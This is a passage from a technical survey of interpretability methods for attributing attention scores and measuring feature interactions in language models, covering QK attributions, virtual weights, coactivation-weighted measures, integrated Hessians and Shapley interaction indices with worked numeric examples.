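The researchers traced "Yes" back to a feature for properties that a thing could plausibly have, and "No" back to a feature for statements that clash. Both features received strong input from features on the "banana" token, many of them general noun features, and those inputs did not make clear why the outcomes differed. The difference was in which heads carried the edges. One set, which they named concordance heads, carried them in the yellow case, and another set, the discordance heads, carried them in the red case. In the concordance heads, yellow features on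 the query side raised the score when paired with banana features on the key side, and red features lowered it. The signs were reversed in the discordance heads. A graph that freezes attention would not have shown the comparison between banana and colour, because it takes place inside the attention scores.

On the yellow prompt, the researchers turned a "yellow" feature down and a "red" feature up, but only in the query-side input to these heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling up the output of even one such head was enough to flip the answer. Turning "No" into "Yes" through the concordance heads took stronger steering than the reverse through the discordance heads. One possible reason is that several concordance heads each test a different aspect of a claim, and "Yes" requires a match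 on all of them.

The same heads responded in the same way to "18+5=23?" and "18+6=23?", so their role is not specific to fruit. The weights are consistent with this role. Across feature pairs, the strengths $B(D_m, D_n)$ tend to be positive in the concordance heads and negative in the discordance heads. The eigenvalues of the QK matrix, which don't depend on the choice of features, tend to follow the same pattern. The researchers still call their conclusion preliminary, and they don't know how many kinds of property these heads can check.

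### What the softmax ignores

The main weakness of QK attributions is that the model never uses a score by itself. Adding the same constant $c$ to every key's score multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax by $e^c$, which cancels:

$$\frac{e^{s_j + c}}{\sum_m e^{s_m + c}} = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_m e^{s_m}}$$

In the table above, the head attends more to "Mary" than to "John" because of the $-10$ in the list for "John". The list for "Mary" doesn't explain this difference on its own. Its only non-zero term is the 6 from "name next" and "first name", and the same pair also adds 6 to the score of "John", so deleting it from both lists would leave the weights unchanged.

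If we ignore normalisation and rotary embeddings, the autoencoder's bias is the same at every key. Any term with the bias on the key side therefore shifts all of a query's scores equally and can't change its attention pattern. Terms with the bias on the query side, like those in the "Mary Sue" case, can change it because they pair the bias with features that vary from key to key.

A term added to only one key's score can also be irrelevant to the attention pattern. If a key's score is 20 below the highest score and a feature pair raises it by 6, it is still 14 below, and the key gets less than a millionth of the attention.

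Kamath and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their method computes attributions at every position, including negative ones, so the $-10$ would be in their data. But they have no automatic way to find important inhibitory effects, so someone has to check the other keys by hand. Their interventions on the aunt and banana prompts are reassuring because they ran through the real softmax, but an attribution that hasn't been tested by an intervention deserves much less confidence.

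*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) checks this directly. After injecting a concept into a model's activations, the researchers split the change in the scores into a term from the altered keys and a term from the altered query. They then subtracted one term at a time, recomputed the softmax, and measured the KL divergence between the attention distributions before and after the subtraction. Applied to the two-key example, this measure gives zero for the shared 6 and 2.1 for the $-10$.

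### Comparing one key with the others

Subtracting scores is another way to remove a constant shift. *Copy Suppression* (2023) uses the difference between the scores of the two names in the "Mary" task, for one head:

$$\Delta s = B(x_i, x_{\text{Mary}}) - B(x_i, x_{\text{John}}) = B(x_i,\; x_{\text{Mary}} - x_{\text{John}})$$

The difference between two keys' scores is also bilinear, so it splits into pairs in the same way as a single score. With many keys, it isn't always obvious which other key's score to subtract.

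Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, compare each key with all the others. On their conference poster, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, they define the relative attention from position $i$ to position $j$ as

$$r_{ij} = s_{ij} - \frac{1}{i-1} \sum_{m \le i,\; m \ne j} s_{im}$$

With two keys, this is the gap between their scores. In the example, the shared pair contributes $6 - 6 = 0$, the pair of "name next" with "John" contributes $-2$, and the pair of "John twice" with "John" contributes $+10$, for a total of 8. The largest contribution is now the inhibitory term that was missing from the list for "Mary".

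Relative attention is linear in the scores, so it doesn't saturate either. If key $j$ gets more than an even share of the attention, $a_{ij} > 1/i$, then $r_{ij}$ is positive, because the exponential is convex. If a key scored no higher than the average of the others, the others' exponentials would average at least as much as its own, so its share could not exceed $1/i$.

The converse is false. Suppose three keys have scores 5, 10 and $-10$. The first key's relative attention is its score minus the average of the other two, $5 - 0 = 5$, but its weight is only 0.007 because the second key receives nearly all the weight. The average counts the second and third keys equally, whereas the third has almost no effect on the softmax. Relative attention therefore removes the effect of a constant shift but doesn't measure how much a term changes the attention weight.

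Franco and Crovella combine it with a singular value decomposition, which writes the QK matrix as a sum of matched query-side and key-side directions. For each case of strong attention, they look for the smallest set of directions that accounts for the relative attention, then for the smallest set of earlier components that wrote along those directions. The method needs one forward pass and no autoencoder. The sets of directions were consistently small.

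The directions come without labels, and their meaning is less certain than that of autoencoder features. For ACC++, the 2026 revision of this method, Franco and colleagues had a language model describe tens of thousands of such signals. They counted a signal as interpretable if its description fitted the contexts where the signal was strongest, and did so significantly more often than it fitted random contexts. By this test, 63% of the signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

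### Following a score back to the input

Explaining a score by features or components does not show where those came from. In *Every Component is a Lookup*, Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026) address this with a method called UNPACK, which repeats the decomposition until it reaches the input tokens. UNPACK divides the residual stream by component (heads, MLP layers and embeddings) and uses no autoencoder.

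They handle the constant shift by measuring how much a component's contribution varies across keys. With the query held constant, each earlier component adds some amount to the score of every key, and the component's strength is the standard deviation of those amounts. In the example, the strength is 0 for the feature pair that adds 6 to both names, 1 for the pair that adds 2 to "John", and 5 for the pair that subtracts 10. This measure ranks the pairs sensibly, although it discards the sign of each contribution.

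To trace a prediction, UNPACK starts with each component's direct contribution to the target logit and passes that credit backwards. At an attention head, it divides the credit first among source positions and then among the earlier components that wrote to those positions. Its simplest form follows only the keys. The fuller form also follows the query and the value, and gives each of the three routes a third of the credit, though no measurement supports this equal split.

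The correct name receives the most credit far more often when all three routes are traced than when only the keys are. Chen and colleagues tested three variants of the method on 100 prompts of the "Mary" task in GPT-2 small. Across the variants, the correct name received more credit than any other token in 1–21% of prompts with keys only and 51–97% with all three routes. Part of that difference comes from the first token absorbing credit as an attention sink, but with that token excluded the ranges are still 38–58% and 98–99%. In the two-key example, too, a trace that follows only the keys would miss whatever component gave the query the information that "John" had appeared twice.

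High credit for the correct name is weak evidence that the method works, since the model copies that name and any reasonable method should find it. So they also traced the logit of the repeated name relative to the correct one. With all three routes and the best-performing variant, the first mention of the repeated name received 22% of the positive credit and the second only 7%, although both are the same token. In control sentences with three different names, the name in the second mention's position received 24% when it was the target. The circuit detects the repetition at the second mention and starts to suppress the name there, and the method's scores seem to reflect this. The first mention received more credit than the second in all five Pythia models tested, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

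UNPACK also recovered three known connections between groups of heads in this circuit, including the one from previous-token heads to the keys of induction heads. The expected heads appeared among the top 100 contributors in at least 95% of traces, but Chen and colleagues had to look at the right route for each connection to see this. In a ranking by total credit, MLP layers and early heads come first simply because so many paths run through them, so the method is less useful when the circuit isn't already known.

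They tested it only on that task. They also note that it decomposes what the model computed on a given input and does not predict what the model would do after a change.

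## Interaction strength from weights and from averages over many inputs

QK attributions and UNPACK explain what a model computed on one input. To measure how strong a connection is across inputs, a researcher can start from the model's weights, which are the same for every input, or average the attributions over many inputs.

### Virtual weights

Ameisen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of route by which one cross-layer transcoder feature can influence a later one. The source's output can reach the target directly along the residual stream, attention heads can carry it there from another position, or it can act through other features. The virtual weight measures only the direct route:

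$$V_{st} = \Big(\sum_{\ell=\ell_s}^{\ell_t-1} D_s^{\ell}\Big) \cdot E_t$$

Here $\ell_s$ and $\ell_t$ are the layers of the source $s$ and the target $t$, $D_s^{\ell}$ is the decoder vector with which the source writes to layer $\ell$, and $E_t$ is the target's encoder vector. A source in layer 3 writes to layers 3, 4 and 5 before a target in layer 6 reads the residual stream, so the sum has three terms. An ordinary transcoder feature writes to only one layer, so the sum has one term and $V_{st}$ is the fixed dot product that Dunefsky and colleagues use.

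The virtual weight doesn't depend on the prompt, because it contains only trained parameters and the residual stream only adds. The source's direct contribution on a prompt is this weight times the source's activation. Layer normalisation rescales contributions by a different amount on each prompt, but it rescales all direct contributions to a target at a given position by the same factor, so their order stays the same.

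### Why paths through attention are harder

As with ordinary transcoders, a route through one attention head has a fixed part, $E_t \cdot W_O W_V D_s$, which the head's attention weight rescales on each prompt. A researcher could calculate the fixed part for every head, but Ameisen and colleagues note that the numbers are useful only if one knows when each head attends to the source's position, and that they leave out routes through several heads in succession. They think a solution will probably require learned features for attention, or interpretable replacements for the heads.

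Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, give an example of how much context matters even in a simple circuit. They used transcoders for the MLP layers of GPT-2 small and sparse autoencoders for the embeddings and attention outputs, and held the attention patterns fixed. They call a circuit local if it explains an intermediate feature and global if it explains the logits, so "global" here does not mean valid on all inputs.

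One of their local circuits explains a feature that is active inside square brackets. In the text "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4", the feature for an opening bracket supplied 104.1% of the in-bracket feature's activation at the "1" tokens, 102.6% at "2" and 314.2% at "3". Shares above 100% are possible because other features, such as the one for a closing bracket, subtract from the total. On average, 83.8% of the opening bracket's contribution came through one head in layer 1. Part of that route was the same at every token, but the head's attention to the opening bracket weakened with distance, and one pair of brackets had closed by the "3".

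Ge and colleagues call the constant factor between two transcoder features "edge invariance". They expect that if a target's main source becomes active on another input, the target will usually activate too, unless new negative inputs suppress it. The closing bracket is one such input. A fixed positive weight therefore gives the direction and rate of one contribution but doesn't guarantee that the target will activate.

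Their method for finding larger circuits, Hierarchical Attribution, also needs a prompt. During a backward pass, it discards any feature whose attribution falls below a threshold and blocks the gradient there, so earlier features get no credit for effects that run through the discarded feature. On 20 prompts of the "Mary" task, this recovered more of the target logit than discarding the weak features after the backward pass.

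### Reading a circuit from its weights

Dunefsky and colleagues tested how much they could learn from the fixed factors by trying to identify features without seeing any text. They could use activations and circuits from prompts whose text was hidden, and anything they could calculate from the weights. For one feature in GPT-2 small, the circuit on a hidden prompt led back to several early features, which the weights connected to semicolons, years such as 1973, an opening parenthesis and surnames. They guessed that the feature responds to semicolons in citations. The text that activated it most strongly included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

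Many first-layer features respond to a single token, so they can almost reveal the hidden tokens. In six of the case studies, the researchers therefore barred themselves from using prompt-dependent information about first-layer features. The case studies are few and qualitative, but the blind procedure protects against reading an expected meaning into a circuit.

They also studied how GPT-2 small continues "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year. They analyzed one prompt and found a head in layer 9 that feeds important features in the MLP of layer 10. They then used only weights to find the first-layer features with the strongest connections to those later features through that head. The tokens that most activate these first-layer features included two-digit numbers, which make up only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. This is good evidence that the fixed factors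 contain real structure, but the researchers needed a prompt to learn which head to examine.

### Interference

A large virtual weight doesn't necessarily mean that the model uses the connection. A transcoder can have millions of features that share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions. Their vectors can't all be orthogonal, so almost every pair has a nonzero virtual weight.

Some of these accidental weights will be large. If the vectors had length 1 and pointed in random directions in 1,000 dimensions, a typical dot product would be about 0.03 in size. With 10 million source vectors, the largest dot product with a given target would be about 0.16, more than five times the typical size. Trained features don't point in random directions, so this is only a rough guide.

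A large virtual weight between two features is called interference when it has no effect on real text. This can happen when the two features are never active together. When the target is active, the source is off and contributes nothing. When the source is active, the target stays below its threshold, and the connection makes no difference if the target would have stayed there anyway. Ameisen and colleagues found many apparent cases in their 18-layer model. For example, many of the largest virtual weights of a feature that promotes the names of games connected it to features with no clear relation to games.

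In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) describe interference weights as a central obstacle to moving from explaining single examples to explaining the whole model. They say they studied attribution graphs mainly to avoid interference. A graph for one prompt leaves out inactive features, and with them most of the accidental connections.

In later experiments on a trained transformer, researchers removed individual virtual weights and measured the change in training loss. They found helpful and harmful weights across the whole range of sizes, so discarding all weights below a certain size would remove some helpful ones and keep some harmful ones.

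### Restricting the domain to addition

Ameisen and colleagues tried two remedies. The simpler one is to study only features active on a narrow task. They took all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=", with a and b from 0 to 99, and kept features active on at least 10 of them. For the 18-layer model, they published the virtual weights among 2,931 features prominent on this task. These features form about 4.3 million pairs, compared with about 50 trillion for the 10 million features of their largest transcoder for this model.

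Within this set, they could interpret most of the connections. Some features detect a property of one operand, such as a last digit of 6. Others act as entries in a lookup table, such as one that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. The lookup features feed features for properties of the sum. For example, the "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" features both feed features that promote answers ending in 5. A parallel set of less precise features estimates the size of the sum. For $36 + 59$ in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one path gives a last digit of 5 and another gives a value near 92, and together they lead to 95.

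The need for lookup features follows from the way a feature adds up its inputs. If attention to the two operands stays the same across prompts, a feature that reads both operands directly has a pre-activation $h$ with one term for each operand. Any four numbers then satisfy

$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4)$$

If both terms on the left exceed the feature's threshold, at least one term on the right must exceed it too. A feature that detects a sum of 5 in a single step would therefore also respond to $1+3$ or $2+4$, so the model needs an intermediate step. This holds for every pair of operands, which no number of separate attributions could establish.

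Interventions on $36 + 59$, each of which negated the original values of a group of features, support the division into two paths. Negating the features for a last digit of 6 disrupted the last-digit path but left the estimate of size mostly intact, and the model answered 98. Negating those for a last digit of 9 made it answer 91. The tens digit stayed 9 both times, although the circuit has no simple explanation for the last digits 8 and 1.

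Restriction to addition prompts works well because a researcher can list every prompt and knows the right answer to each, which is true of few other tasks. It doesn't remove all interference, since two features can each be active on ten addition prompts but never on the same one.

### Weighting by coactivation

The other remedy uses data on which features are active together. Let $a_i$ be the activation of the source, $a_j$ the activation of the target, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over a dataset. Expected residual attribution (ERA) is the source's average direct contribution, counted only when the target is active:

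$$V^{\mathrm{ERA}}_{ij} = V_{ij}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(a_j > 0)\, a_i\big]$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}(a_j > 0)$ is 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise. Weakly active features often respond to unrelated things, so Ameisen and colleagues prefer a version that gives more weight to inputs on which the target is strongly active. They call it target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA):

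$$V^{\mathrm{TWERA}}_{ij} = V_{ij}\; \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}$$

For a virtual weight of 2 and four inputs, the calculation looks like this:

| Input | Source $a_i$ | Target $a_j$ | $\mathbf{1}(a_j > 0)\, a_i$ | $a_i a_j$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

ERA is $2 \times 0.25 = 0.5$, and TWERA is $2 \times 0.5 / 1 = 1.0$. If the dataset had four more inputs on which both features were off, ERA would fall to 0.25 but TWERA would still be 1.0. ERA therefore tends to be higher for targets that are active often, which matters when comparing connections to different targets.

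Both measures are zero for a pair of features that are never active together, however large their virtual weight. When Ameisen and colleagues ranked the connections of the game-name feature by TWERA, many more of the top connections made sense. Another game-name feature and one for Ultimate frisbee stayed among them, while many unrelated features dropped out.

They also point out that TWERA does more than remove interference, because it gave high scores to many connections with extremely small virtual weights. Suppose a second source has a virtual weight of only 0.1 but activations of 0, 12, 12 and 0 on the same four inputs. Its TWERA is 1.2, higher than the first source's 1.0, even though its virtual weight is 20 times smaller. This score correctly reflects that the second source adds 1.2 to the target on each of the two inputs where the target is active, but it depends on the choice of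 text as much as on the model. In a dataset where the second source and the target were active together less often, the ranking could reverse even with the same weights.

Inhibition is a more serious problem. On input 1 in the table, the source adds 6 to the target's pre-activation but the target stays off, so something else must be suppressing it. If a third feature subtracts 10 and is never active together with the target, its ERA and TWERA are both zero. The more reliably a feature suppresses its target, the closer its scores are to zero, and coactivation data alone can't distinguish this inhibition from interference.

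This happens in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where Ameisen and colleagues found that features for familiar people and things suppress features for being unable to answer, and that this suppression helps explain some false answers. They found the suppressed features by comparing prompts about a known name, Michael Jordan, with prompts about an unknown one, Michael Batkin. To automate more of the search, they suggest looking for features that would become active if a single other feature were removed.

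Neither measure includes paths through attention. Two features that interact only when a head carries information from one position to another can therefore have a score of zero, even if their interaction is strong and frequent.

### Averaging local attributions

An average of local attributions can include attention and the original MLP layers, because each attribution already takes account of whatever the model did on that input. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, calculated the attribution $A_{ij}(x)$ from feature $j$ in one layer to feature $i$ in the next by integrated gradients, along a path from zero to the actual activations. They then took the root mean square over a dataset $\mathcal{D}$:

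$$E_{ij} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}} A_{ij}(x)^2}$$

They avoided a plain sum because positive and negative attributions would cancel, as the two-key head's effects did when the prompt pair appeared in both orders.

Some cancellation remains in transformers because Bushnaq and colleagues add the contributions from all source positions before squaring the total. If a feature contributes 3 to a target from one token and $-3$ from another, the sum for that input is zero, and the feature and target look unconnected.

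Their features come from linear transformations of the activations rather than from sparse autoencoders. The method first discards directions in which the activations hardly vary. It then collects the gradients between adjacent layers over the dataset, discards directions that have little effect on the next layer, and rotates the rest so that each should affect few features there. To test the result, they deleted connections in order of $E_{ij}$, smallest first, and counted how many they had to keep to preserve performance. This also tests whether the average is a good measure of a connection's importance.

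The results on small networks were encouraging but uneven. In transformers trained to add numbers modulo 113, the new features needed fewer connections than principal components across the attention layer in all five models, but across the MLP layer in only three. In image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, the new features always needed fewer connections, and 25 between each pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original. One direction in each layer separated animals from vehicles. When the researchers set this direction to its average value for the correct category, accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%, which is strong evidence that they had understood what the direction does.

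The method failed on language models. In GPT-2 small, the first four directions tracked a token's position in the text, but most of the others had no clear meaning. The researchers could delete 80–95% of the connections if they let the loss rise by up to 0.1, which they consider a relatively large increase. The remaining graph was too dense to interpret. Principal components did about as well as the method.

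Bushnaq and colleagues suspect the cause was their assumption that a layer has no more features than dimensions. If so, the result is evidence against their choice of features, but it doesn't show how well a root mean square would work with features from a sparse autoencoder.

### Training features to have few connections

Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, used sparse autoencoders and made sparse connections part of the training. They trained one autoencoder on the input of an MLP layer and another on its output. The Jacobian $J$ is the matrix of slopes of every output feature with respect to every input feature, and the training loss penalises its size:

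$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{MSE}(x, \hat{x}) + \mathrm{MSE}(y, \hat{y}) + \frac{\lambda}{k^2} \sum_{i,j} |J_{ij}|$$

The first two terms are the errors in reconstructing the layer's input $x$ and output $y$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With around 32,000 features on each side, the full matrix would have about a billion entries for every token. But each autoencoder allows only $k$ features to be active at once, so at most $k^2$ entries matter, or 1,024 when $k = 32$. Training the pair takes about twice as long as training one ordinary autoencoder.

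In Pythia-410M, the method produced far fewer large Jacobian entries than ordinary autoencoders did, averaged over 10 million tokens, and reconstruction was only slightly worse. The same method found much less sparsity in a transformer with random weights. This suggests that the sparse connections reflect something the model learned and not just the training penalty, which applied to both models.

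Farnik and colleagues also report that the MLP layer is approximately linear in these features, which makes a gradient a better estimate of the effect of a large change in a feature. The slope between two particular features could still differ across inputs. An average count of large entries can't show whether it does, because different pairs could account for those entries on different tokens. The method also covers only one MLP layer at a time and doesn't address attention.

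### One number for a relation that varies

A researcher who averages attributions over a dataset can also check how widely they vary between inputs, which is impossible with an attribution from one prompt. The average alone doesn't show this variation. A connection with an attribution of 1 on every input has a root mean square of 1, and so does a connection with an attribution of 10 on 1% of inputs and zero on the rest.

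Averaging over more prompts doesn't help when the relation between source and target varies across them. For example, a route through the two-key head from a source feature on "Mary" might have a fixed part of 2, while the gap is 8 on half the prompts and $-2$ on the other half. The slope from source to target is then 2.0 on the first half and 0.24 on the second, with an average of 1.12. A larger sample would estimate this average more precisely, but the average would still predict the wrong effect on every prompt. An interaction whose sign changes with context could even have a signed average of zero.

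The full distribution would at least show that there are two groups of prompts. In the earlier breakdown of this head's scores, the gap is 8 or $-2$ depending on whether the query contains the feature for "John has appeared twice". If this feature separates the two groups, a researcher can replace the average with two accurate numbers, one for each condition. But the strength of the connection between two features then depends on a third, and in a transcoder with millions of features, there are millions of candidates for the third.

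## Measuring interactions that are not additive

When the strength of a connection depends on a third feature, a researcher can't predict the joint effect of two sources by adding up their separate effects. The part that the sum leaves out is the interaction. Let $f$ be the output of interest, and let the sources $A$ and $B$ each be on or off. Then

$$I_{AB} = f(A,B) - f(A) - f(B) + f(\varnothing)$$

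where $f(A)$ is the output with only $A$ on and $f(\varnothing)$ is the output with neither on. Put another way, the interaction is the effect of switching on $B$ when $A$ is on, minus the effect of switching on $B$ when $A$ is off. It is zero if the two effects simply add.

### Logic gates and backup heads

| Sources on | AND | OR | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 0 | 1 | 1 |
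| Both | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Interaction | $+1$ | $-1$ | $-2$ |

The interaction is positive for AND, because neither source has an effect without the other, and negative for OR, because the second source adds nothing once the first is on. Edin and colleagues illustrate OR with Judea Pearl's example of a firing squad. If two soldiers fire and either shot would be fatal, stopping only one of them makes no difference, so testing them one at a time makes it seem that neither is responsible for the death.

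With XOR, switching on $B$ raises the output by 1 if $A$ is off and lowers it by 1 if $A$ is on. MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris use this gate to illustrate how the sign of an input's attribution can depend on the other input. The effect of $B$ averages to zero over the two states of $A$, and the effect of $A$ averages to zero over the two states of $B$, although the two inputs together fully determine the output.

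One example from a language model is the backup heads in the "Mary" circuit, which seem to copy the name only when the primary heads are not doing so. According to *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), removing all eleven primary and backup heads from GPT-2 small lowers the margin between the right and the wrong name, originally 2.57, by 1.30. The effects of removing each head on its own add up to only 0.67. Removing eleven random heads had a roughly additive effect, so the excess is not just a result of removing many heads at once.

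MLP layers can also compensate for one another. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) examines the early MLP layers of GPT-2 small on prompts where the model must supply a year later than the one given. MLP 2 overlaps in function with both MLP 1 and MLP 3, so each layer in these pairs matters more when the other is removed.

An additive model can explain most of the variance in effects even when some interactions are large. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) reports an interaction of 1.83 logits between two groups of heads, about six times the effect of removing the primary heads alone. A model that only summed a separate response for each group still predicted the effects of unseen combinations with an $R^2$ of 0.752. The remaining quarter of the variance comes from interactions and anything else the additive model missed.

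There is also limited evidence that additivity is good enough for some components. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) measured the interactions within 184 pairs of important MLP neurons in Llama-3.2-3B and summed them for each of 16 prompts. The sums correlated only weakly ($r = 0.20$) with the error of the additive prediction, and the paper concludes that the interactions are noisy and that an additive ranking is adequate. However, with only 16 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for this correlation runs from about $-0.3$ to $0.6$, and large interactions of opposite sign can cancel in the sums.

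### One pair of sources in two contexts

Suppose $A$ and $B$ each add 6 to the score gap in the head that selects between "Mary" and "John", and let $f$ be the attention weight on "Mary".

| Starting gap | Neither on | One on | Both on | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-2$ | 0.119 | 0.982 | 0.99995 | $-0.84$ |
| $-8$ | 0.0003 | 0.119 | 0.982 | $+0.74$ |

When the gap starts at $-2$, either source alone is enough to move the attention to "Mary", so the pair acts like an OR gate. When it starts at $-8$, one source raises the attention weight on "Mary" only to 0.119 and both are needed, as in an AND gate. The model's weights and the amount each source adds to the score of "Mary" are the same in both rows. The only difference is that the competing key, "John", scores 6 higher in the second row.

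A QK attribution would give each source 6 in both contexts, which is correct for the score but doesn't show whether one source is enough. The signed mean of the two interactions is about $-0.05$, so the sources would seem to hardly interact. The root mean square, about 0.80, shows that the interaction is strong, but it doesn't show the interaction's sign or that the competing key controls that sign.

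### Why second derivatives also saturate

A gradient treats each source separately, so second derivatives might be the next thing to try. For very small changes in two sources $a$ and $b$, the interaction is the mixed second derivative $\partial^2 f / \partial a\, \partial b$ multiplied by both changes. The Hessian contains this derivative for every pair of sources.

Let $a$ and $b$ run from 0 (off) to 1 (on), so that $f = \sigma(d_0 + 6a + 6b)$, where $d_0$ is the starting gap. Then

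$$\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial a\, \partial b} = 36\, p(1-p)(1-2p)$$

where $p$ is the current weight on "Mary". The factor $p(1-p)$, which makes the gradient vanish in a saturated head, appears here too. With both sources on and a gap of 10, the formula gives about $-0.002$, whereas the true interaction is $-0.84$.

In the other context, the estimate is large but has the wrong sign. With both sources on, the gap is 4 and the formula gives $-0.61$, but the true interaction is $+0.74$. The softmax curve is flattening out at a gap of 4, which makes the sources look redundant even though both are needed to reach that gap.

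*SmoothHess* (2023) averages the Hessian over a Gaussian cloud of points around the input, using only gradient evaluations. This would help in a saturated head if the cloud were wide enough to reach the steep part of the softmax, so the result depends on the width the researcher chooses. Computation and memory grow with the square of the number of input features, and the Hessian for an ImageNet image has around $10^{10}$ entries.

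Memory is a problem for transformers too. In *Visual Analytics for Generative Transformer Models*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) wanted interaction scores for pairs of tokens but found the Hessian infeasible for larger models, so they summed attributions to attention weights over all heads instead. Edin and colleagues modified the ordinary backward pass partly because they also considered higher-order gradients too computationally demanding.

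### Integrated Hessians

Integrated gradients avoids saturation by averaging the slope along a path from a baseline. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, extended this to pairs by applying integrated gradients to its own output. The attribution $\phi_i(x)$ of input $i$ is itself a function of all the inputs, so one can ask how much input $j$ contributed to it. For $i \neq j$,

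$$\Gamma_{ij}(x) = (x_i - x_i')(x_j - x_j') \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\, \frac{\partial^2 f\big(x' + \alpha\beta(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i\, \partial x_j}\, d\alpha\, d\beta$$

where $x'$ is the baseline. Janizek and colleagues average over several baselines from the training data when no single one is an obvious choice. The values for all ordered pairs, together with a self-term $\Gamma_{ii}$ for each input, add up to $f(x) - f(x')$.

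In a network that has learned XOR, integrated gradients gives the inputs the same attributions when both are on as when both are off. The plain Hessian is zero at all four input combinations because the network is saturated there. Integrated Hessians detects the negative interaction because its path crosses the region where the output changes.

Integrated Hessians also finds the right sign in both contexts of the two-key head. With both sources off as the baseline, $\Gamma_{AB}$ is about $-0.19$ from a gap of $-2$ and $+0.14$ from $-8$. Adding the equal term $\Gamma_{BA}$ doubles these values, but they are still less than half of $-0.84$ and $+0.74$, because the method moves part of the joint effect into the self-terms. For a pure product $x_i x_j$ with both inputs at 1 and a baseline of zero, the interaction is 1, but integrated Hessians gives 0.25 to each of the two ordered pairs and 0.25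 to each input's self-term. Its values are shares of the total change and don't measure the effect of switching two sources on and off.

ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. Janizek and colleagues therefore replace each ReLU with a smooth approximation before computing the interactions, keeping the trained weights the same.

One extra backward pass through a gradient gives the interactions of one source with all the others at one point on the path, so computing all pairs among $n$ sources at $k$ points takes about $nk$ such passes. In a small five-layer network with 500 inputs, the method was practical, while a sampled version of the Shapley interaction index would have taken an estimated 1,000 hours for 1,000 examples.

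Janizek and colleagues applied the method to a transformer, DistilBERT, but only to its input words. In "this movie was not bad", DistilBERT had a positive interaction between "not" and "bad" and classified the sentence as positive. A simpler convolutional network had mostly negative interactions, such as the one between "movie" and "bad", and classified the sentence as negative. Janizek and colleagues also found saturation among words. Several negative adjectives describing the same noun interacted positively with one another, because each additional adjective has less effect when the prediction is already negative.

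### Shapley interactions

Switching sources fully on and off avoids derivatives. Measuring every pair among the 144 heads of GPT-2 small takes 10,441 runs on each prompt: one with all heads intact, 144 with one head removed and 10,296 with two removed. But this measures each pair with all the other heads in place, and the interaction may differ when some of them are removed.

The Shapley interaction index, which Grabisch and Roubens introduced in 1999, averages over those possibilities. Let $N$ be the set of $n$ sources, and let $\Delta_{AB}(T)$ be the interaction of $A$ and $B$ when the sources in $T$ are also on and the rest are off. Then

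$$\phi_{AB} = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{A,B\}} \frac{t!\,(n-t-2)!}{(n-1)!}\, \Delta_{AB}(T)$$

where $t$ is the number of sources in $T$. The weights sum to one and give every size of $T$ the same total weight. The Banzhaf interaction index instead weights every set equally. As in activation patching, the researcher must choose what value counts as "off".

Suppose a third source $C$ in the two-key head lowers the score of "John" by 6, and the gap is $-8$ when all three sources are off. The interaction of $A$ and $B$ is then $+0.74$ when $C$ is off and $-0.84$ when $C$ is on. With three sources, both indices weight these cases equally, so the result is $-0.05$. Each value is correct for its context, but the two nearly cancel in the average. An index for all three sources would capture the difference, because their three-way interaction is $-0.84 - 0.74$, or about $-1.59$.

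Another limitation of the original index is that its values don't sum to the model's output. *InstaSHAP* (2025) describes later versions, such as the Shapley-Taylor index, whose values do. These versions divide the credit differently but need the same measurements.

Exact calculation takes $2^n$ runs per prompt, one for each subset of the $n$ sources. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) did this for ten heads of the "Mary" circuit in GPT-2 small. Running all 1,024 subsets on five samples of prompts took about 21 minutes on a single CPU. Heads with the same role were mostly redundant, while a pair of early heads that work in sequence was mostly synergistic, meaning the two did more together than separately. The full circuit has 26 heads, and its 67 million subsets would take more than two and a half years at the same speed, while covering all 144 heads in the model this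 way would be impossible.

### Scaling to hundreds of inputs

Recent methods handle more inputs by assuming that only a few interactions are large. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) handles about 1,000. It masks carefully chosen sets of words, records the output, and recovers the important combinations with an algorithm for correcting errors in noisy messages. In "Her acting never fails to impress", SPEX identifies "never" and "fails" as a combination, whereas methods that score single words credit each word separately with making the review positive.

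SPEX needs about 20,000 model runs for 100 inputs and interactions of up to five words. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced this number about tenfold in *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that when a large group of words interacts strongly, smaller groups within it usually do too. In their tests on sentiment and image captions, more than 80% of the groups formed by removing one member from a strong interaction were also among the strongest interactions. Decision trees learn such patterns efficiently, so the method fits an ensemble of trees to the model's outputs on masked inputs and calculates the interactions from the trees.

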